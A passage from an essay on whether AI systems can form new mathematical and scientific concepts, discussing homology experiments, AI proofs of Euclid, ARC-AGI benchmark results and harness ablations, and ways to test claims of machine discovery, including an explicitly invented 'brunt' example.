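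The system therefore contributed something by selecting a useful combination. However, its set of variables is fixed, so it cannot name b₁ and build further concepts from it, and therefore does not meet Haase's closure condition.

### The same data in front of language models

Aggarwal and colleagues also gave five language models the data on spheres and rings, with each surface represented by a row of eight numbers with no labels. The models had to produce an interesting formula that was true of much of the data. The researchers read the answers and counted a run as successful if the answer identified the rows as descriptions of polyhedra and referred to homology in some form.

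They ran six prompts ten times each. Some contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider linear maps. A seventh prompt contained a much stronger hint, the phrase "invariants of shape".

| Model | First six prompts | Seventh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 60 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
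| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 of 60 | 0 of 10 |

All of these models had learned about homology in training, so the test was whether they would notice a familiar concept rather than form a new one. In some failed runs, Opus 4.8 and other models found patterns in the numbers but connected them to unrelated parts of number theory.

One of Astra's failures came close. It described every row exactly, using a whole number t and a number s that is either 1 or −1. In its formula, a shape has t + s + 1 vertices, 3t edges and 2t faces. V − E + F is therefore s + 1, which is 2 for the spheres (s = 1) and 0 for the rings (s = −1). Astra had separated the two kinds of shape using s, which is Euler's quantity minus 1. The run counted as a failure because Astra described the rows as lying on two parallel lines and did not mention shapes.

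The small system would also fail this test, because it doesn't interpret its formulas. The researchers recognised b₁ in its output, much as Lenat recognised numbers in AM's bags. The experiments therefore don't show that the system forms concepts better than a language model does. They do suggest that a model can be excellent at proving theorems and still overlook what mathematicians would find interesting in a table of numbers. Aggarwal and colleagues say their tests of language models were not systematic, and they don't claim that such models could never do better.

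### Proofs that return to first principles

If machines use concepts differently from people, their proofs may show it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three language models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, a model could cite Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions, and any earlier proposition, but it was not given Euclid's proof of it. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. Li and colleagues compared the models' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition.

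In Heath's edition, 87% of the citations are to earlier propositions and 13% are to the definitions, postulates and common notions. These foundations make up about 40% of the citations in Opus's proofs and over 47% in Astra's. The propositions that the models cite also tend to come from earlier in the book than those cited in Heath's edition. Telling Astra to prefer later, more developed results made almost no difference.

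Proposition 18 of Book V is a clear example. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid proves this from three other propositions in the same book, whereas the model started from the definition of proportion.

Some of the difference arises because Euclid often relies on a definition or postulate without citing it, whereas the models had to list everything they used. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed the same route as Euclid's and differed only in how much detail they cited, and about 27% took a different route. But these citation habits cannot explain why the models also chose earlier propositions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to modern mathematics, and that Euclid is only one human author.

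They suggest that people prove intermediate results partly to save mental effort later. A model that can keep track of a long argument needs them less. The same may apply to concepts that shorten proofs, since a system that can write 17 million lines of code has less need than a person for an idea that would reduce them to a hundred pages.

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compares how people and AI systems write about research. It covers 11 problems that AI systems had solved or made substantial progress on, and 58 papers by people who had worked on the same problems. Ding matched AI and human texts of similar length, which gave 31 comparisons, and used software to score each text on six qualities. The software was trained to recognise each quality from other papers. For "raising further questions", for example, it was trained by comparing papers about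 open problems with ordinary research papers.

The table gives the average difference between AI and human texts in standard deviations, which measure how much the human papers on a problem differ from one another.

| Quality | AI score minus human score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
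| Stating assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raising further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

The second row matches what experts found in the quasi-Riemann proof. Most of the human papers appeared while their problem was still open, so their authors had more reason to discuss limits and what to try next. That is a simpler explanation for the fifth row than a difference in open-ended reasoning, which requires new questions as well as new answers. Ding stresses that the study measures how people and AI systems present their work, not how they think.

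### Theorems and understanding

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, signed an open letter about AI in mathematics. They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight, as quoted by Li and colleagues. If they are right, a list of solved problems is an unreliable measure of progress in mathematics, particularly once machines can solve problems without anyone gaining the understanding that used to come with the solutions.

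*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Tao argued that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance of them. After someone finds a proof, he said, mathematicians must verify it, explain it, publish it and work it into the body of knowledge they pass on to later generations. AI is strong at producing proofs and improving quickly at verifying them, but he thinks the other stages still need sustained human involvement.

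The Riemann proof had reached the second of these stages when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) ask what mathematicians had gained by then. Mathematicians could explain why they accepted the theorem, but they still had to find out why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else those ideas might lead.

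In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians value proofs because proofs are intelligible and shareable. Someone who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone else's word for it. A computer can check a formal proof without understanding it in this way, and the person running the computer doesn't need to understand it either.

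They are right that certification doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, but "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians can now drop the condition from the many theorems they had proved of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", which is a gain in knowledge even if nobody ever reads the 17 million lines.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) says he thinks his profession has long rewarded the wrong product, and he uses one of his own theorems as an example. Stating the theorem precisely and proving it were straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. He considers two definitions in the paper that presented the theorem the real innovation. He later used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture, which brought him far more prestige than the definition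 had.

These definitions clearly count as concepts, since Bessis and others reused them. The example shows that proving a theorem can be the easy part once somebody has found the right concepts. Bessis admits that research isn't always like this, and the quasi-Riemann proof was very hard even though the concepts were available.

How much the AI proofs of 2026 achieved depends partly on what one means by progress. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes two models. On the "checklist model", mathematics advances by solving problems that people have designated as important, and by this standard the AI systems of 2026 were extraordinarily successful. On the "generative encounter model", mathematics is open-ended and unfinished, and its direction depends on human purposes and experience. This second standard is closer to open-ended reasoning in the stronger sense,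 for which solving famous problems is much weaker evidence.

### Is a better search enough?

Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica, sees combining known results as AI's main strength. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) points out that a mathematician may have read hundreds of papers, but a language model has in effect read millions and can try many combinations with little effort. He thinks that great mathematics depends above all on its questions, and that these come from human imagination. The homology system did generate its own conjectures, but its designers had chosen their subject.

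Gangloff argues in more detail that today's systems cannot create new conceptual primitives. Mathematical discovery programs such as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve search for an object of a type that the problem already specifies, such as a set with certain properties. By contrast, in the nineteenth century Évariste Galois explained why the solutions of some fifth-degree equations can be written with roots and those of others cannot. He did this by associating each equation with a group, a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions, though nobody had told him to look for one.

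When Gangloff wrote this in August 2026, he also noted that nearly all the headline results of self-directed AI discovery were examples or constructions. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about every zero of a function, so AI-assisted proofs have now gone well beyond finding examples. This does not refute his main claim, since proving a general statement need not involve a new type of object. The experts' account of the quasi-Riemann proof fits his view rather well.

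Gangloff's opponents reply that current systems may only need more computing power, better search methods or more training. He answers that a more thorough search for one type of object will never produce another type. But this is true only if the type is fixed. The definition of a group takes a few lines of Lean, so a program that searched through possible Lean definitions would eventually reach it, along with an enormous number of useless ones. The difficulty would then be recognising which definitions are worth keeping, as it was for Cyrano.

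Gangloff concedes that every new definition is built from existing primitives at some level. He suggests that a genuinely new concept is typically short and opens up results that people could not prove before. An explicit definition adds no theorems in the old vocabulary, so this must mean results that nobody could find before. He calls his view a bet, which he would lose if a machine proposed a new category of object that later turned out to be valuable.

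The mathematician Timothy Gowers also sees judgement as the difficulty. According to Gangloff, Gowers found in August 2026 that AI systems could search more widely than any mathematician but were worse at deciding which lines of thought to abandon. This is a weakness in guiding the search, and developers may be able to overcome it with training.

Aggarwal and colleagues give some reason to think that judgement about concepts could develop too. Nobody told their system that Betti numbers were interesting. It used them because they helped it produce long statements that the prover could prove. A larger system with a stronger prover might find useful concepts in areas that people have not explored. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and their system also produced trivial and false statements. In an unexplored area, somebody would have to pick out an unfamiliar concept from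 hundreds of formulas without knowing what to look for.

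## How could one tell that a concept is the machine's own?

The designers of the homology system knew which concepts to look for in its output and exactly which variables they had supplied. An outsider judging a claim of machine discovery usually knows neither. Researchers have proposed several tests for such cases, but the tests measure quite different things.

### Outputs that the designers cannot explain

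Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), turned Lovelace's objection into a test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* sets it out, a machine passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from processes that the machine can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain the output from the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.

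The blog post *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015) quotes an example from the original paper. A robot in a car factory attaches a spare tyre to the bumper by mistake, and some designers see the result as the first step towards a new type of car. Bringsjord and colleagues say the robot has not originated anything, because a hardware error or a programmer's bug caused the mistake. They add that computers do unintended things because people are "not smart and careful enough".

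This is a good reply to Turing's point about surprise, but it also counts against their own test. Designers who fail to predict an output because of carelessness or limited intelligence may fail to explain it for the same reasons, so their failure to explain it is weak evidence that the machine originated anything.

The word "cannot" is also a problem. Before Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network does clock arithmetic, nobody could explain its answers. If "cannot" means "cannot at present", the network passed the test until they explained it and then failed, although the network had not changed. If it means "could not with any amount of effort", nobody can ever establish that a machine has passed.

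One objection, from the encyclopedia's entry, is that the test does not specify how detailed an explanation must be. Nobody can explain in complete detail why a long program printed 3.16 and not 3.17, so almost any complex program would pass if that much detail were required. At a very general level, we can explain any output by saying that the machine took some input, processed it and produced an answer. But we can say the same of people, so by that standard nobody would count as creative.

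Mark Riedl's later version, Lovelace 2.0, drops the requirement about explanation. According to Research & Development World, a human evaluator chooses a type of creative work and criteria for it, and a referee checks that the request is possible. This version is easier to run, but the evaluator has to state the request in existing concepts, so a machine can satisfy it without forming new ones.

Kazakçı (2014), in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and requires the machine to design concepts of things that do not yet exist and then find ways to build them, as Leonardo da Vinci imagined a human-powered flying machine centuries before engineers built one. In Kazakçı's view, ordinary machine learning cannot do this because people supply both the objects and the categories, and the program only learns which objects belong in which category. People do supply the labels in a training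 set, but a network develops the features in its hidden layers itself. The requirement to find a way to build the thing is still useful, because a program can easily generate endless descriptions of things that do not exist, such as winged horses.

### Skills that nobody prepared for

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that the measure accounts for the knowledge the system starts with, the experience it gets, and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before. Suppose two programs play a new game equally well, but one needed a million practice games and a book of openings, while the other needed a hundred games and only the rules. The second is more intelligent by this measure.

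Unlike the Lovelace test, the measure takes into account what designers supplied and does not depend on whether they understand the result. But it requires tasks that neither the system nor its developers anticipated, so Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes each puzzle as a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid within two attempts.

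The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the concept of an object and some basic geometry and arithmetic. Children typically have this knowledge before age four. A solver without the concept of an object would have to form it, but a language model has learned about objects from human writing. Because people designed the puzzles around these concepts, a useful concept that people lack is unlikely to help solve them.

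A solver can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose the smallest shape disappears in all three examples and is also red each time. A solver that deletes red shapes will pass if the smallest shape in the new grid is red too. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) uses groups of puzzles that each vary a single concept, which makes such shortcuts less likely to work across a whole group.

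Developers can prepare for a type of puzzle once it is well known, even without seeing the particular puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the competition on ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's second version, rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

### Games without instructions

The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with games whose goal the player is never told. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each step the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of colour codes and a set of legal actions, with no rules or list of objects. The score compares the player's number of actions with that of people new to the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

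| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The March and July scores come from Zeng and colleagues, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports the November score of 100%, and Zvi Mowshowitz gives the other two November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

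Zeng and colleagues compare the player to a physicist, who must decide which parts of an observation are objects and which of their properties matter before writing down a law. BACON's programmers made those decisions for it. In ARC-AGI-3 the player has to make them, so a machine that succeeds has done at least some of the work that BACON's critics called the hardest part.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning. One note begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" and records the level, the direction a hub is facing and the lengths of some moving parts. If the model reuses such a description to plan its moves, it has formed a concept of that game's mechanism. But hubs, directions and lengths are familiar ideas, and the designers restricted the games to core knowledge. The games therefore test whether a model can choose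 and combine concepts for an unfamiliar situation, and give little evidence of whether it could form a concept absent from its training.

Earlier models seem to have failed at combining what they learned. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 attempts by two models that scored under 1%. In one common failure, a model correctly identified an action's local effect but misunderstood the game as a whole.

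The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the symbolic models that Astra built, but pointed out that outsiders don't know how robust the ability is or much about how the system works. This also makes Chollet's measure hard to apply, because outsiders can measure a model's skill but can't measure how efficiently it acquired that skill without knowing how many similar games it practised on.

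### Training on old texts

One way to control what a model has learned is to train it only on text written before a concept existed. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a system on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026) reports the proposal.

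Some of the theory's main ideas are older than 1911. Gangloff discusses Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump from experience to new axioms. Zahavy's example of such a jump is Einstein's equivalence principle, which implies that someone in a small windowless room cannot tell whether gravity is holding them to the floor or the room is accelerating upwards. Einstein published this principle in 1907, and mathematicians had described curved spaces in the nineteenth century, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could learn both ideas from that text. It would still have to connect them and find the equations, which would be a great achievement, but it would not have to make the jump that Zahavy considers crucial.

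In 1911 Einstein also calculated how far the sun bends starlight that just grazes it, and got about half the figure that general relativity predicts. The test could therefore be scored by the figure a model derives, without judging whether its answer sounds like relativity. A model that derived the larger figure from a general theory would have gone beyond Einstein's 1911 calculation, unless the answer had leaked into its training text.

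Researchers have already trained models on old texts. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) used GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It imitated the style of the period much better than a modern model did, but wrote less coherently. It was trained on 26.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, over 500 times as many. If a model like GPT-1914 failed to derive relativity, it might be because it was too small or was trained on too little text.

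It is hard to rule out that later text has leaked into a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models trained on old texts by asking about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A model that correctly answers a question about an event after its cutoff date has probably seen later text. A correct answer about an earlier event doesn't show that the model learned it from an old text, because it may have come from a modern account. The paper acknowledges that a model can appear free of later text even when some has leaked in. A single misdated physics textbook could spoil the relativity test.

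The question can also give away the answer. Asking a model to explain gravity by the curvature of spacetime supplies the main idea of general relativity, and asking why Mercury's orbit drifts points to one of the right clues. In the homology tests, a single phrase about shape was enough for Claude Fable 5.2 to succeed every time. If researchers run a model a thousand times and publish the one answer that resembles relativity, the discovery looks like the model's, but the researchers used their own knowledge of relativity to choose that answer.

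### Taking away one part at a time

A removal experiment removes something that people supplied to a system and measures how much worse the system does. The 1911 test is a very large one, since it removes more than a century of text. Changing the software around a model takes far fewer resources.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with and without two settings that retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. Turning them on tripled its score. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. Its low score without them was therefore partly due to a set-up that discarded its reasoning.

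Zeng and colleagues supplied guidance as well as memory. Their software, Schema, has a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol scored 13% on the public games without Schema and 95% with it. The score with Schema is slightly inflated because Schema replayed games with weak results at a higher effort setting and kept the better score, but this can hardly account for most of the difference. People supplied the method of investigation, and the model wrote the program for each game.

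A large drop in score without the method shows that the system needed it, just as it needs a power supply, but not that the method contained the discovery. GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.9% on a different set of games without Schema, so stronger models may not need people to supply this method.

Removing one part at a time can also hide a contribution. Suppose a prompt contains two hints, and the machine succeeds 90% of the time with either or both but only 5% of the time with neither. An experimenter who removes only one hint at a time will conclude that neither matters. This risk applies to complicated systems such as the agent described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), which scored 76% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and Frieder attributes its success to many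 choices that complement one another. To find out what such a system contributes, experimenters have to remove parts in combination as well as one at a time.

### Checking a claim of discovery

Suppose a company announces that its language model has discovered a new property of metals, "brunt", which predicts how soon a part will crack. Brunt is the size of a metal's crystals multiplied by the speed at which it cooled. Investigators first search the training text for the same quantity under another name and do not find it. They then repeat the work 20 times with everything the company supplied, and the model finds brunt in 18 runs. Finally, they change each of the four things a designer can supply and do 20 more runs for each change. All the numbers are invented.

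| Supplied by people | What the company did | What the investigators change | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Gave the model columns for crystal size and cooling speed | Supply microscope images and temperature logs instead | 2 of 20 |
| Starting facts | Told the model that a single hidden property explains the cracks | Delete that statement | 15 of 20 |
| Guidance | Directed the model to study cooling after its early attempts failed | Let the model choose each step | 13 of 20 |
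| Standard | Picked brunt from 300 proposals | Make the model choose its best proposal before anyone tests it on new metals | 12 of 20 |

The two columns made the largest difference, so the model relied heavily on people to choose its variables. But it usually found brunt without the hint or the company's directions, and in 12 runs it also recognised which of its proposals was best. The investigators could reasonably say that the model formed the concept of brunt from variables that people had chosen. They should also test the model with several kinds of help removed at once, and check whether it can reuse brunt in another problem, such as deciding how to cool a new metal.

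Suppose a doctoral student had discovered brunt. Teachers would have supplied the concepts of crystal size and cooling speed, textbooks would have supplied the facts, a supervisor would have suggested looking at cooling, and examiners would have decided that the result was worth a degree. With only images and temperature logs, the student might have failed too. Even Einstein had help with general relativity from Marcel Grossmann, who introduced him to the mathematics of curved spaces. If we credit a machine with a concept only when people supplied none of the ingredients, we must deny almost every human discoverer the same credit.

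The student's own account of where the idea came from may be unreliable, since Gangloff cites evidence that people confidently give wrong causes for their own behaviour. Comparing the student with others who had the same education and data is more informative. The student deserves a lot of credit if hundreds of them had studied the same two columns without thinking of brunt. Both the student and the machine deserve less if a simple program that multiplies pairs of columns finds brunt in a second.

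Engineers can restore a machine to its original version and run it again without a particular hint, which a supervisor cannot do with a student who was given the hint about cooling. They can repeat this as often as they like, provided they have kept the original version and a record of everything they gave the machine.
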